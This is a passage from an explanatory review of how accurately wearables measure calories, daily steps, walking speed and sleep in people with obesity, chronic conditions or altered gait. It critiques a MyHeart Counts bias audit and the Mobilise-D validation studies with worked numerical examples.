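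The argument for separate models is still serious. If the same heart rate or arm movement represents different amounts of energy in lean and heavy people, a single model without information about body composition will usually be more accurate for the larger group. A model trained only on people with obesity avoids this. But separate models have less data to learn from, and they need a dividing line. With a cut-off at a BMI of 30, a person could move from one model to the other by losing a kilogram, and their calorie count might change abruptly. BMI is also too crude a measure of body fat to choose the right model reliably. Researchers have tried a compromise for predicting daily steps, adapting a general model to each group.

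Giving a single model better information about the wearer avoids the dividing line. When Keytel and colleagues added measured fitness to their equation, it explained 83.3% of the variation in energy use, up from 73.4%, which implies that the typical error fell by about a fifth. A watch could use a body fat reading from a bathroom scale, although such scales also have errors. It could also estimate fitness from the wearer's workouts, but Apple describes learning from runs, which suggests that people who never run may benefit less.

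Calibrating the watch to the individual would be more direct. Measurement Toolkit's *Heart rate monitors*, a guide for researchers, notes that the relationship between heart rate and energy use varies considerably between people and is not linear at low effort. It recommends recording each person's heart rate during gentle exercise for which energy use is known or measured. Stepping on and off a box of fixed height at a steady pace might be enough, since the work of lifting the body depends mainly on weight and height climbed. The energy figure would still be approximate for people who move less efficiently, so researchers would need to check the method against a gas analyser in people with obesity before it was used in watches.

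## Predicting daily steps for people with chronic conditions

An app can set a personal step goal by forecasting how much the wearer will walk the next day. If people with diabetes or joint problems tend to walk less, even an accurate forecast will give them lower goals. *Uncovering Bias in Personal Informatics* was one of the first audits to examine health conditions alongside gender, age and ethnicity. It found that a forecasting model predicted high activity less often for people with diabetes than for everyone else. When the researchers adapted the model to people with diabetes, it predicted low activity for all of them, including those who were active.

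The audit is good evidence of unequal outputs but weaker evidence of unequal accuracy, because it did not report the model's error for each group. Even so, two of its results suggest an accuracy gap.

### The MyHeart Counts data

Stanford University launched MyHeart Counts, an iPhone app for studying heart health, in March 2015. *Physical activity, sleep and cardiovascular health data for 50,000 individuals* (Hershman, Bot and colleagues, 2019) reports that 48,968 people had joined by late October. Only 4,920 of them, about one in ten, shared daily records such as step counts from HealthKit, the iPhone's store of health data. Participants reported their own diagnoses in surveys.

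The auditors split these people into two groups by each of eight attributes. Four were self-reported health conditions (diabetes, hypertension, a heart condition and a joint problem). The others were gender (male or female), ethnicity (white or non-white), age (under 65, or 65 and over) and BMI (18.5 to 25, or outside that range). Two-way splits make the groups larger, but the BMI split puts someone underweight in the same group as someone with severe obesity.

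The model used a person's hourly step counts from the past 48 hours to predict whether their activity would be high or low the next day. The paper does not state how many steps counted as high. The model was a long short-term memory network, a type of neural network designed for sequences. In earlier work, a network of this design forecast daily step counts with a mean absolute error of 1,087 steps. Two other types of network gave nearly the same results in the audit, so the findings probably do not depend on the choice of network.

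### The disparate impact ratio

The auditors measured bias with the disparate impact ratio, counting a high-activity day as the favourable outcome:

disparate impact ratio = share of high-activity days in the smaller group ÷ share in the larger group

By convention, a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 is acceptable. The lower limit is the "four-fifths rule" from US guidelines on hiring, and the upper limit is its inverse (1 ÷ 0.8). The auditors calculated the ratio for the activity that phones and watches had recorded, then for the model's predictions.

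The ratio doesn't measure whether the predictions are correct. If 20% of people with diabetes and 40% of other people actually reach the high-activity level, a perfect model would score 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5, well outside the acceptable range. The table compares this model with two bad ones, using 1,000 people in each group.

| Model | Predicted high, diabetes | Predicted high, others | Ratio | Sensitivity, diabetes | Sensitivity, others |
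|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 200 | 400 | 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Picks 30% of people at random | 300 | 300 | 1.0 | 30% | 30% |
| Always right for others, often wrong for people with diabetes | 400 | 400 | 1.0 | 50% | 100% |

The last model misses half the active people with diabetes and wrongly labels 300 inactive ones as active, yet its ratio is ideal.

The auditors chose the measure knowing that it assumes every group is equally able to be active. Their appendix calls this the "we're all equal" view and contrasts it with "what you see is what you get", in which recorded differences reflect real ones. Assuming equal ability is reasonable for ethnicity but much harder to defend for joint problems, which can make walking painful. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, argue that predictions unrelated to group membership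 may make sense in hiring but not in medicine, where group membership can be informative about a patient's symptoms.

The same appendix lists measures that would have tested accuracy, including the difference in sensitivity between two groups, but the audit does not use them in its main results.

### Seven sources of harm

The auditors organised their findings with a framework that traces harm to different stages in building and using a model. The stage determines which remedy might work. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, give the example of a heart attack detector that misses more cases in women because it was trained on too few women's records. Adding more of these records improves the detector. In the same example, a colleague tries this remedy on a model that rates job applicants, but it doesn't help because the human ratings used to train the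 model were skewed against women.

The table lists the framework's seven sources, with examples of how each could affect a step forecast.

| Source | How the harm arises | Possible example in step forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | The data accurately reflect an unequal world | People with a disability have fewer safe places to walk |
| Representation | The data include too few people from a group | Few participants have diabetes |
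| Measurement | A recorded quantity is a poor stand-in for the real one, or is less accurate for one group | A phone misses steps while it lies on a desk |
| Aggregation | One model serves groups for whom the same data mean different things | A long walk predicts another active day for most people, but a day of rest for someone with arthritis |
| Learning | A choice made in training widens the gap | Fine-tuning teaches the model that a whole group is inactive |
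| Evaluation | The test data or the error measure hide the problem | The test includes only healthy adults |
| Deployment | People use the model for something other than its original purpose | An app turns a forecast into a goal |

### Unequal data

The World Health Organization reports that people with disabilities and chronic diseases often have less access to safe, affordable places to be active. The auditors cite this as a historical source of bias. They did not measure its effect in MyHeart Counts, but an accurate low step count can still reflect this lack of access, which a low step goal would not change.

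The dataset underrepresented women, with about one for every five men, and had a smaller share of people with hypertension than the US population. The shares of people with joint or heart problems were closer to national figures, but these groups were still much smaller than the groups without the conditions.

The number of people with diabetes was probably very small. Hershman and colleagues found that 698 (3%) of the roughly 23,350 participants who answered a question about medication took a drug for diabetes or prediabetes. At the same rate, about 150 of the 4,920 people who shared daily data would have taken one. This is only a rough estimate of the number with diabetes, because some people with diabetes take no medication for it. If a fifth of the 150 were highly active, the audit's most striking result, about active people with diabetes, would depend on around 30 people.

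In the recorded data, the disparate impact ratio was below 0.8 for people with diabetes, people with joint problems and non-white participants. It was borderline for women and for people outside the healthy BMI range. Age, hypertension and heart conditions made no significant difference. The auditors treat the low ratios as a sign of uneven sampling, as if the study had recruited active people without diabetes and inactive people with it. That is possible, but the same ratios would appear in a representative sample if people with diabetes walk less.

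Some of the difference could also come from the devices. About 33% of the data came from iPhones, 11% from Apple Watches and 56% from other companies' apps and wearables. Among people with diabetes, 97% had at least one record from another company's product, compared with 90% of people without it. Among people with a heart condition, 38% owned a watch, compared with 26% of those without one. These products count steps differently, and the audit could not determine how much that affected each group's totals.

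A phone also misses any steps its owner takes without it. *OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a later release of data from the same study and points out that HealthKit does not record whether someone was inactive or had left the device behind. Someone who takes 6,000 steps but leaves the phone on a desk for a third of them has a record of 4,000. A model that predicts 4,000 will look accurate, because the incomplete record is also the reference measurement. The same problem arises if a step counter misses the steps of someone who walks slowly or shuffles.

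### Leaving out the diagnosis

The auditors trained two versions of the model to test whether withholding personal attributes would make its predictions equal across groups. The "unaware" version received only the 48 hourly step counts, and the "aware" version also received the eight attributes. Both predicted high activity less often for women and for people with diabetes or joint problems, and the relative gap was largest for diabetes.

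Leaving out the diagnosis doesn't work because step counts contain proxy features, which are inputs that partly reveal an attribute the model isn't given. For example, if people with diabetes in the training data tend to take few steps in the evening, a model can learn to treat quiet evenings as a sign of low activity, even though it has no data on who has diabetes. Removing the proxy isn't practical either, because the model needs past steps to predict future ones.

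Data from wearables can reveal a lot about a person's health. *Beyond Sensor Data* (2025) tested a model that Apple researchers had trained on behavioural data such as daily activity. Given a man with heart failure and a man without it, the model ranked the first as more likely to have the condition about 83% of the time. Given two people aged 36 to 49, only one of whom took calcium-channel blockers, a common treatment for high blood pressure, it ranked that person as more likely to take them about 75% of the time. Steps from 48 hours would reveal less, because the model used many more kinds of data.

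A low ratio for diabetes in the predictions is unsurprising, since the ratio was also low in the recorded data. The hypertension result is more informative about the model. People with and without hypertension had recorded similar levels of activity, but the model predicted high activity less often for those with it. This was the largest change between data and predictions for any attribute. For any group,

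share predicted high = share truly high + false highs − missed highs

If two groups have equal true shares of highly active days but the model predicts unequal shares, its errors must differ between the groups. For example, 30% of days might be highly active in both groups, while the model predicts high activity on 30% of days for people without hypertension and 21% for people with it. The model would then underestimate activity on a net 9% of days for people with hypertension. The audit gives its ratios only in charts and does not report the underlying errors, so the actual size of this accuracy gap is unknown.

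The audit does not establish why this happened. One possible reason is that activity is less predictable in people with hypertension. Suppose that in one group 30% of people are active every day and the rest never are, while in another group everyone is active on a random 30% of days. Both groups have the same share of high-activity days, but the best a model can do for the second group is to predict a 30% chance for everyone, every day. If it labels a day "high" only when the chance is above 50%, it will never label a day "high" for that group. The same problem could affect anyone whose illness has good and bad days.

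By Suresh and Guttag's definition, a gap between groups is aggregation bias if the same step history leads to different step counts the next day in different groups. The audit classifies its results as aggregation bias, but unequal outputs alone do not show that this was the cause. The cause matters because Suresh and Guttag warn that making predictions independent of group membership will probably not fix aggregation bias. They suggest models that allow for differences between groups, such as one that learns a separate but related task for each.

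The auditors also compared people who belonged to two of the smaller groups with everyone else. For nearly every attribute they combined with diabetes, the ratio was further from 1 than for diabetes alone. It was furthest from 1 for people with both diabetes and a heart condition and for people with diabetes aged 65 or over. An audit that checked each attribute separately would have understated these differences.

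These combined groups must have been tiny. About 14% of MyHeart Counts participants who answered the question reported heart disease. If heart disease were unrelated to diabetes, only about 20 of the 4,920 people would have had both. The conditions often occur together, so the true number was probably higher, but the result is still uncertain. Also, people with two illnesses may actually walk less than people with one, and the ratio does not separate that from model error.

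### Fine-tuning by group

Developers often adapt a general model to a particular person or group to try to make it more accurate for them, as with calorie models for people with obesity. The auditors first trained the network on everyone. They then froze all of it except the last layer, which turns the patterns the network has found into a prediction, and retrained that layer separately for each group. This produced one version for people with diabetes, another for people without it, and so on for the other attributes.

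Fine-tuning did not significantly improve performance for either group. For every attribute, it also left the ratio further from 1 than in at least one of the general models, though ethnicity was a borderline exception. The model fine-tuned for people with diabetes always predicted low activity, so its ratio was zero.

The audit's clearest evidence of unequal accuracy is that the model missed all the active people with diabetes, so its sensitivity for high activity in this group was 0%. This failure would not show up in overall accuracy. For example, if 20% of the group's days were highly active, a model that always predicted low activity would still be right 80% of the time.

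The model may have reached this result simply by learning the group's average too well. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 40% of days are highly active in people without diabetes, the odds before the model looks at anyone's steps are 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67. If the share is 20% in people with diabetes, the odds are 0.25. Suppose two people, one from each group, have the same busy two days behind them, and this triples the odds of another active day:

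without diabetes: 0.67 × 3 = 2.0, a 67% chance, so the model predicts high activity

with diabetes: 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, a 43% chance, so the model predicts low activity

The model would predict a high-activity day for someone with diabetes only if their recent activity more than quadrupled the odds of one. If 48 hours of step data never provide evidence that strong, the model predicts a low-activity day for everyone with diabetes. The probabilities could be correct, and the harm would come from converting them into a yes-or-no answer at a 50% threshold. An app that used the probability itself, or forecast a number of steps, would still distinguish active people from inactive ones.

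Fine-tuning on one person's data, which the audit did not test, might avoid this problem because the model would learn that person's average instead of the group's. But new users would have little data, and half the participants in the later OpenMHC release contributed eight days' worth or less.

### A balanced test set

The auditors also tested whether the choice of test data could hide bias. They compared a random test set with an "ideal" one, for which they chose people so that the recorded ratio was exactly 1. The same models looked less biased on the ideal set. The auditors conclude that developers should test on data that resemble the people who will use the product.

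This is good advice, but the ratio would have improved on a balanced test set even if the model had been equally accurate for both groups all along. Suppose the model identifies 80% of active people and wrongly labels 10% of inactive people as active, with or without diabetes. With true shares of 20% and 40%, the predicted shares are

diabetes: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%

others: 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 10% = 38%

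The ratio is 24 ÷ 38, or 0.63. If the test set is balanced so that 40% of each group is active, both predicted shares are 38% and the ratio is 1.

A balanced test set therefore removes the part of the ratio that comes from real differences in activity. Any remaining departure from 1 must come from unequal errors, so the balanced set is useful for finding an accuracy gap. A random test set is better for estimating how many people in each group will receive a high or low goal. Developers need both test sets. They also need sensitivity and specificity for each group, because opposite errors can cancel in the ratio.

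### When a forecast becomes a goal

The model predicts how much people will walk, so an app that uses its predictions as goals, which are meant to influence how much they walk, risks what Suresh and Guttag call deployment bias. A low goal, set because people with the same illness walk little, may discourage someone who could safely do more. But giving everyone the same high goal could also be discouraging, and painful for someone with a bad knee. The auditors accept that the fair choice depends on one's point of view.

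Whether a low forecast is unfavourable depends on how the app uses it. *Multimodal Physical Activity Forecasting in Free-Living Clinical Settings* (Mamun, Leonard and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called MoveSense that would send a reminder to anyone who is predicted to miss their step goal, so a low forecast would bring extra help. If the model predicted high activity too often for people with diabetes, some who needed the reminder would not get it, although the disparate impact ratio would count those forecasts as favourable.

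MoveSense also provides some of the few figures on forecasting for people who are ill. The researchers tested it in studies that enrolled 58 US veterans with prediabetes and 60 patients with sleep apnoea to use its apps. The lowest mean absolute error was 1,677 steps. In predicting whether someone would pass a step threshold the next day, the model was right 72% of the time for the veterans and 79% for the sleep apnoea patients.

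The error of 1,677, compared with 1,087 in MyHeart Counts, does not establish that forecasts are worse for people with chronic conditions, because the participants, devices and models all differed. MoveSense also had no healthy comparison group, so it cannot show an accuracy gap. Its accuracy on the step threshold is hard to judge without knowing how often people passed it. If they fell short on 79% of days, a model that always predicted they would fall short would be right 79% of the time.

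### Checks on other data

The auditors repeated parts of their analysis on two other datasets. One of these, LifeSnaps, followed 71 people, many recruited through universities, for more than four months. The auditors trained a model on the same next-day task and compared its outputs by gender, age and BMI. They found no significant differences, but think the small sample may be the reason.

That is very likely. A ratio of 0.8 could mean that 40% of men and 32% of women get a high prediction, a difference of 8 percentage points. With about 35 people in each group, each counted once as active or inactive, the estimated difference would be uncertain by about 23 points either way. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of how audits of clinical risk models fail, notes that a clean result can mean there is no disparity, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small. All three could apply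 to the LifeSnaps check, which did not include any health conditions.

The other dataset, MIMIC-III, contains the records of more than 38,000 intensive care patients. The auditors examined models that predict death in hospital. Recorded deaths were fairly even across groups, but the predictions differed for women, elderly people, people without insurance and people who did not speak English. As with hypertension in MyHeart Counts, a difference that appears only in the predictions suggests unequal errors. But MIMIC-III is not a wearable dataset, and this check did not compare patients by diagnosis either, so neither dataset shows whether the results for diabetes, joint problems and hypertension hold elsewhere.

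More recent evaluations of wearable models mostly compare demographic groups. *Beyond Sensor Data* reports subgroup results by age, sex and ethnicity, even though its tasks include detecting illnesses. *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (2026) adds BMI. It forecasts Fitbit data and checks, within each group, whether the forecasts are as useful for predicting health as the real recordings. If they were much less useful in one group, the forecasts would be losing information about its members.

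OpenMHC is the closest to a repeat of the audit, because it uses data from the same study and tests forecasts of steps and other measurements for the next 24 hours. Schuetz and colleagues compared results by age and sex only. Relative to a simple forecast, their best model reduced the error by about 37% for both women and men, by 35% for people under 40 and by 40% for older people. These percentages do not show whether the forecasts were equally accurate across groups, because each group's improvement is measured against the simple forecast's error for that group. Reducing the average error from 1,000 steps to 630 is a 37% improvement, and so is reducing it from 2,000 to 1,260.

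The OpenMHC dataset includes self-reported diagnoses, so researchers could use it to compare forecasting errors between people with and without a condition. Small groups would still be a problem, since only about 17 of the 827 people in the forecasting test would have a condition that affects 2% of participants. A convincing audit would probably have to recruit people with the condition deliberately, as MoveSense did, and use the same devices to follow a similar group without the condition.

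## Measuring walking in people with altered gait

Motion sensors tend to measure walking less accurately in people who walk slowly, shuffle or limp. The best evidence comes from Mobilise-D, a European project that tested a lower-back sensor on healthy older adults and on people with one of five health conditions. In everyday life, the mean absolute error in walking speed was 0.09 metres per second (m/s) for the healthy group and 0.11 to 0.13 m/s for the other groups. Slow walking explains part of this gap but probably not all of it, because people with Parkinson's disease had larger errors than healthy people who walked at similar speeds.

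### From movement to steps and speed

Each time a foot lands, it jolts the body, and an accelerometer on the lower back records a peak. *Assessing real-world gait with digital technology?* (Micó-Amigo, Bonci and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 algorithms that measure walking from these recordings. One of them first combines the sensor's three axes into a single overall acceleration, so a tilted sensor matters less. A filter then removes variation faster than 3.2 cycles per second, a limit above the roughly 1.7 peaks per second produced by walking at 100 steps per minute. The algorithm marks each remaining peak above a threshold as a step and groups steps close together in time into a bout of walking.

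Speed depends on cadence, which is the number of steps per minute, and on stride length, which is the distance covered by two steps:

speed (m/s) = cadence ÷ 120 × stride length (m)

Someone who takes 100 steps per minute with a stride of 1.2 m walks at 1.0 m/s.

Stride length is the harder part, because a sensor on the back doesn't record where the feet land. The usual method treats the standing leg as an upside-down pendulum. The hips rise as the body passes over the leg and sink as the legs spread apart, so a longer step produces a larger rise. If the leg has length l and the hips rise by h, then

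step length = 2 × √(2lh − h²)

The software also multiplies the result by a correction factor. For a leg of 0.9 m, a rise of 4 cm means a step of 53 cm, and a rise of 1 cm means a step of 27 cm. If noise adds half a centimetre to the measured rise, the long step comes out 6% too long and the short one 22% too long, so the same noise causes a much larger percentage error when someone shuffles. The model also assumes that people walk straight and symmetrically, which isn't true when they limp or turn.

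### How steps disappear

A fixed threshold can work well for healthy adults but fail for people with altered gait. The table gives an invented example of one minute of walking by three people.

| Walker | Height of peaks | Steps taken | Counted at 0.15 g | Counted at 0.10 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult | 0.30 g | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Person with a limp | 0.18 g on the strong leg, 0.12 g on the weak leg | 80 | 40 | 80 |
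| Person who shuffles | 0.08 g | 90 | 0 | 0 |

At the higher threshold, the software misses every second step of the person with a limp. Their steps are 0.75 seconds apart, so the detected steps are 1.5 seconds apart. If the software ends a walking bout after 1.2 seconds without a step, it will find no walking at all. With a threshold of 0.07 g (1 g is the acceleration due to gravity), the software would detect all three walkers' steps, but it would also count more movements that aren't steps, such as shifting in a chair.

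Micó-Amigo and colleagues tested one walking detector with thresholds of 0.10 g and 0.15 g. Raising the threshold cut sensitivity (the share of walking time detected) from 86% to 77% in healthy older adults and from 73% to 60% in people who had broken a hip. The share of detected walking that was real rose by about the same amount in both groups, from 85% to 91% and from 84% to 89%. The higher threshold underestimated total walking time by 14% in the healthy group and by 27% after hip fracture. With the lower threshold, the errors in total walking time were within 1% and 6%, partly because false detections offset missed walking. The sensitivity estimates for hip fracture are imprecise, with confidence intervals of 60% to 86% at the lower threshold and 45% to 75% at the higher one.

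### The Mobilise-D test

The project recruited 108 people in the UK, Germany and Israel. Twenty were healthy older adults, 20 had Parkinson's disease, 20 had multiple sclerosis, 19 had broken a hip, 17 had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lung disease) and 12 had heart failure. They wore the sensor for two and a half hours while going about their usual activities. The researchers asked them to include stairs, a slope and an outdoor walk if they could.

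The reference system combined motion sensors on both shoes, pressure-sensing insoles and distance sensors at the ankles. In a laboratory comparison with motion-capture cameras, its own error was 0.03 to 0.05 m/s during simulated daily activities. That is good for a portable system, but it is similar in size to the gaps of 0.02 to 0.04 m/s between groups.

Kirk, Küderle and colleagues (2024), in *Mobilise-D insights to estimate real-world walking speed in multiple conditions*, ran the whole sequence of algorithms on the 82 people with usable everyday recordings and analysed the results in two ways. The first compared only matched bouts, where the two systems overlapped by more than 80%. The second used each person's median speed over all the bouts each system found. All figures below are in m/s.

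| Group | People | True speed, matched bouts | Mean signed error, matched bouts | Mean absolute error, matched bouts | Mean absolute error, personal medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy older adults | 17 | 0.72 | +0.04 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Heart failure | 9 | 0.95 | −0.04 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| COPD | 17 | 0.65 | +0.11 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Multiple sclerosis | 13 | 0.67 | +0.09 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Parkinson's disease | 15 | 0.76 | +0.08 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
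| Hip fracture | 11 | 0.66 | +0.04 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Which groups have the largest errors depends on the analysis. People with COPD had one of the largest errors in matched bouts but the smallest in personal medians. People with Parkinson's disease had nearly twice the healthy group's error in personal medians. The sensor estimated their typical speed at 0.71 m/s, but the actual speed was 0.54 m/s.

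Matched bouts made up only about 30% of the total, and in the Parkinson's group they were much faster than that typical speed, so they leave out much of the slow walking in which errors are largest. Averaging heart rate errors over only the readings that pass a quality check has the same problem. Personal medians are closer to what a doctor would see, but with 9 to 17 people per group, one or two individuals could change the ranking.

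### Choosing algorithms by diagnosis

Mobilise-D uses one set of algorithms for healthy people and people with heart failure or COPD, and another for people with Parkinson's disease, multiple sclerosis or a hip fracture. The two sets differ in how they detect walking and estimate cadence.

The benefit appears to be small. After hip fracture, the better cadence method had an error of 7.2 steps per minute, compared with 8.3 for the method that worked best in healthy adults. At that group's average stride of 0.75 m, this improvement reduces the error in walking speed by less than 0.01 m/s. Most of the error in speed comes from stride length, which was off by about 20% in everyday life, compared with about 5% for cadence. The stride length calculation was adjusted for only one diagnosis, multiple sclerosis, for which a different correction factor cut the error from 21 cm to 19 cm.

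Another option is to adapt the software to the person's gait instead of their diagnosis. Micó-Amigo and colleagues tested a foot-contact detector that smoothed the signal more when it was asymmetrical. In people who had had a hip fracture, it found 80% of foot contacts, the same as a simpler version, but 81% of its detections were correct, compared with 89% for the simpler version. This result doesn't rule out other ways of adapting to gait.

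Using different software for different groups can also distort comparisons between them. In the 2023 tests, the reference system measured a cadence of 84.8 steps per minute in people with Parkinson's and 86.0 in healthy adults. With the method assigned to each group, the lower-back sensor gave 89.5 and 87.4, wrongly showing a faster cadence in the Parkinson's group. With the healthy group's method for both, it gave 87.1 and 87.4, which at least put the groups in the right order. That method was also more accurate for people with Parkinson's than the one assigned to them. *Toward an understanding of real-world mobility in Parkinson’s* (2026) used separate sets of algorithms for patients and healthy controls, so the software could account for part of any difference in cadence between them.

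The newest results come from *Mobgap* (Kirk, Kuederle and colleagues, 2026), which describes a free, rewritten version of the software and tests it on the same recordings. The average error in walking speed was 0.10 m/s, ranging from 0.08 in healthy adults to 0.12 in people with multiple sclerosis. The rewrite significantly reduced the error for both groups, but the gap between them stayed at about 0.04 m/s.

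### Sensors on the wrist

Most people wear a motion sensor on the wrist, where arm movements make steps harder to detect. Megaritis, Alcock and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Wrist-Derived Digital Mobility Outcomes in People with Multiple Long-Term Conditions*, analysed wrist recordings from 28 Mobilise-D volunteers who each had two to four conditions. The best-ranked method correctly classified 92% of the recorded time as walking or not walking. But the project's patient groups walked for only about 11% to 17% of the recording on average, so software that never detected walking would have scored between 83% and 89%. Of the time the best method labelled as walking, 37% was not walking.

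The researchers also tried setting the threshold from the size of each person's peaks. For one detector, this raised the share of walking time detected from 55% to 64%, but the detector then overestimated total walking time. Overall, the personal threshold did about as well as a fixed one tuned for the wrist. Megaritis and colleagues expect personal thresholds to work better in new groups of people. This is plausible, but they tuned all the thresholds on data that included these 28 people, so the analysis didn't test it. The analysis also had no healthy comparison group, so it can't show an accuracy gap between these people and healthy people.

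Hogue and colleagues report small step-count errors for recent watches, but these were measured during steady walking in general-population samples. Most wrist trackers in the 2015–2017 studies they reviewed undercounted steps, especially at low speeds, with errors from under 2% to over 26%. Newer watches may count steps more accurately during slow walking, but good results at a steady pace don't show this.

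A walking frame keeps the arms still, so the wrist signal can fall below the threshold for counting a step even if the legs are moving normally. Wearing the device on the ankle might help if its software can count steps from there.

### Is it the illness or the speed?

People with different diagnoses also walk at different speeds, and speed strongly affects accuracy. Micó-Amigo and colleagues found that the typical error in stride length fell below 20% only above 0.5 m/s, and below 10% only above 0.6 m/s. Kirk and colleagues found that the sensor overestimated the speed of slow bouts and underestimated the speed of fast ones.

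This alone could produce a gap between diagnoses. Suppose the error is 0.15 m/s in slow bouts and 0.08 in faster ones, whoever is walking. If 30% of healthy people's bouts are slow, compared with 70% after a hip fracture, the average errors are

healthy: 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.10 m/s

hip fracture: 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.13 m/s

The gap of 0.03 is slightly larger than the real gap in matched bouts, even though the fracture itself has no effect on accuracy in this example.

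Some of the Mobilise-D results fit this explanation. In matched bouts, people with COPD, multiple sclerosis and hip fractures walked at 0.65 to 0.67 m/s and had similar errors of 0.11 to 0.13. COPD mainly affects breathing, and multiple sclerosis can affect balance and coordination. If the type of illness were the main cause, the errors would probably differ more between these groups.

Differences in walking speed don't explain the larger errors in people with Parkinson's disease. In matched bouts, 90% of the Parkinson's group's speeds were between 0.37 and 1.19 m/s, and 90% of the healthy group's were between 0.38 and 1.22 m/s. The average error was still higher in the Parkinson's group, at 0.13 m/s compared with 0.09 m/s. The disease may not be the cause, because the two groups' data went through different algorithms and the Parkinson's group may have walked in shorter bouts with more turns.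 That group also had only 15 people, so a few unusual walkers could have raised its average error.

In laboratory tests by Kirk and colleagues, the type of walking also seemed to affect accuracy. When participants walked slowly in a straight line, the error was 0.08 m/s for Parkinson's disease, multiple sclerosis and hip fracture, and 0.07 m/s for healthy adults. (The paper's figures for healthy adults are identical for slow walks and for all straight walks, so one entry may be a mistake.) In simulated daily activities, with short walks and frequent turns, the errors rose to between 0.18 and 0.21 m/s for the three patient groups but only to 0.12 m/s for healthy adults. So slow walking is probably a large part of the problem, and in some conditions difficulty turning, starting and stopping seems to add to it.

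Walking aids are another possible cause. Thirteen of the 19 people recruited after a hip fracture used one, compared with one of the 20 healthy adults. Neither Mobilise-D study tested the effect of walking aids.

To separate these causes, researchers should run the same algorithms on everyone and compare people with and without a condition who walk at similar speeds, in bouts of similar length. They would need to recruit healthy people who walk slowly. If the accuracy gap disappears, the remedy is a better method for measuring slow walking, which would help slow walkers with any diagnosis. If it remains, the condition may need its own model. The unadjusted gap is still worth reporting, because someone who walks slowly after a hip fracture gets a less accurate reading whatever the cause.

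### Severity, weight and age

Errors can also differ among people with the same diagnosis. Yfantidou and colleagues summarise a study of knee osteoarthritis that used motion and muscle sensors to help patients retrain their gait. Errors were higher in men, in people with overweight and in those with more severe disease. Proposed explanations include altered gait, extra signal noise from the body and a shortage of severe cases in the data. People with severe arthritis may also walk more slowly and weigh more, so comparing errors by severity alone would mix these effects.

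Their review also covers a system that screens for neurological disease from the way people walk. It was less sensitive in younger people, for whom there was little training data, and in older adults when it screened for stroke and traumatic brain injury. More data might fix the problem in younger people, but not necessarily in older adults. Healthy ageing can make a person's walk slower and less even, as a mild stroke can, so the two may be harder to tell apart in older people. Adjusting for speed would not be a simple solution, because slow walking is part of the evidence for the disease. The review does not give the size of these gaps, so it is unclear how many cases the system would miss.

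### Tracking decline

Researchers hope to use walking speed to track a disease or test a drug, but the changes they need to detect are small. *Real-world walking speed as a digital biomarker and outcome measure*, a 2026 review, describes a six-year study in which people with Parkinson's slowed by 2 cm per second each year, compared with 1 cm per second for people without it. The Mobilise-D error for a single walking bout was 13 cm per second in people with Parkinson's. Averaging many bouts reduces the random part of this error.

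As with calorie counts and body fat, an error that varies with walking speed can distort the measured change over time. Suppose a sensor reads 0.02 m/s too high when someone walks at 0.80 m/s, and 0.08 m/s too high when they walk at 0.60 m/s. If the person slows from 0.80 to 0.60 m/s, the sensor shows a fall from 0.82 to 0.68 m/s. That is a decline of 0.14 m/s instead of 0.20 m/s, so the sensor misses 30% of it. The same kind of error could hide part of a drug's benefit.

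Software updates may cause even larger errors. The original Mobilise-D software overestimated speed in matched bouts by an average of 0.06 m/s, while the 2026 version underestimated it by 0.04 m/s. Some of this change may be because the two versions found different bouts. But if a study switched versions halfway through, a shift of 0.10 m/s would look like five years of decline in Parkinson's disease. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the raw recordings and reprocessing them all with one version.

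Discarding short walking bouts improves accuracy but can remove much of the data from the people with the most difficulty walking. Kirk and colleagues got the best results from bouts longer than 30 seconds, but about two-thirds of all bouts were shorter than that. They recommend a 10-second cut-off, partly because some patients would find 30 seconds of continuous walking strenuous. Even this cut-off could affect groups unequally, since bouts under 10 seconds are typical after a hip fracture, according to *Evaluating the Accuracy and Reliability of Real-World Digital Mobility Outcomes* (2025).

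Mobilise-D has since begun testing whether its measurements reflect how ill people are. In *Testing the construct validity of real-world digital mobility outcomes in multiple sclerosis* (2026), 556 people wore the sensor for a week, and an expert panel endorsed 19 of 24 walking measures after comparing them with established disability scales. This is good evidence that the measures are clinically meaningful, but not that they are equally accurate at every level of disability. A sensor that overestimates the slowest walkers' speed can still rank people correctly from least to most disabled.

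## Sleep staging in people with sleep disorders

A motion sensor alone is a poor way to measure sleep because someone lying still may be asleep or awake. Watches also measure heart rhythm, which changes between sleep stages, but sleep apnoea, heart drugs and ageing change it too. The best evidence on how illness affects accuracy comes from models that identify sleep stages from brain waves. Severe apnoea probably lowers these models' scores by about four percentage points, and human experts also have more trouble with such nights. The evidence on watches is much more limited. One radar-based monitor performed better in people with frequent apnoea than in people with mild apnoea.

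### The stages and the laboratory reference

Sleep has four stages. N1 is the drowsy transition into sleep, N2 is ordinary light sleep, and N3 is deep sleep, with large, slow brain waves. In rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, the eyes move quickly, most muscles go limp and vivid dreams are common.

The reference measurement is polysomnography, which records brain waves, eye movements, muscle tone, breathing and heart rhythm overnight. A technician divides the recording into 30-second segments and assigns each a stage, which takes two to four hours according to *40 years of actigraphy in sleep medicine*. The rules leave room for judgement. For example, one criterion for wakefulness is that a particular brain rhythm fills more than half the segment, and two technicians may disagree about whether it does.

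Researchers report how well a device matches the technician as accuracy (the percentage of segments that agree) or as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If someone sleeps for 90% of the night, a device that always shows "asleep" is 90% accurate. Chance agreement is also 90%, so the device's kappa is 0.

### What a watch has to go on

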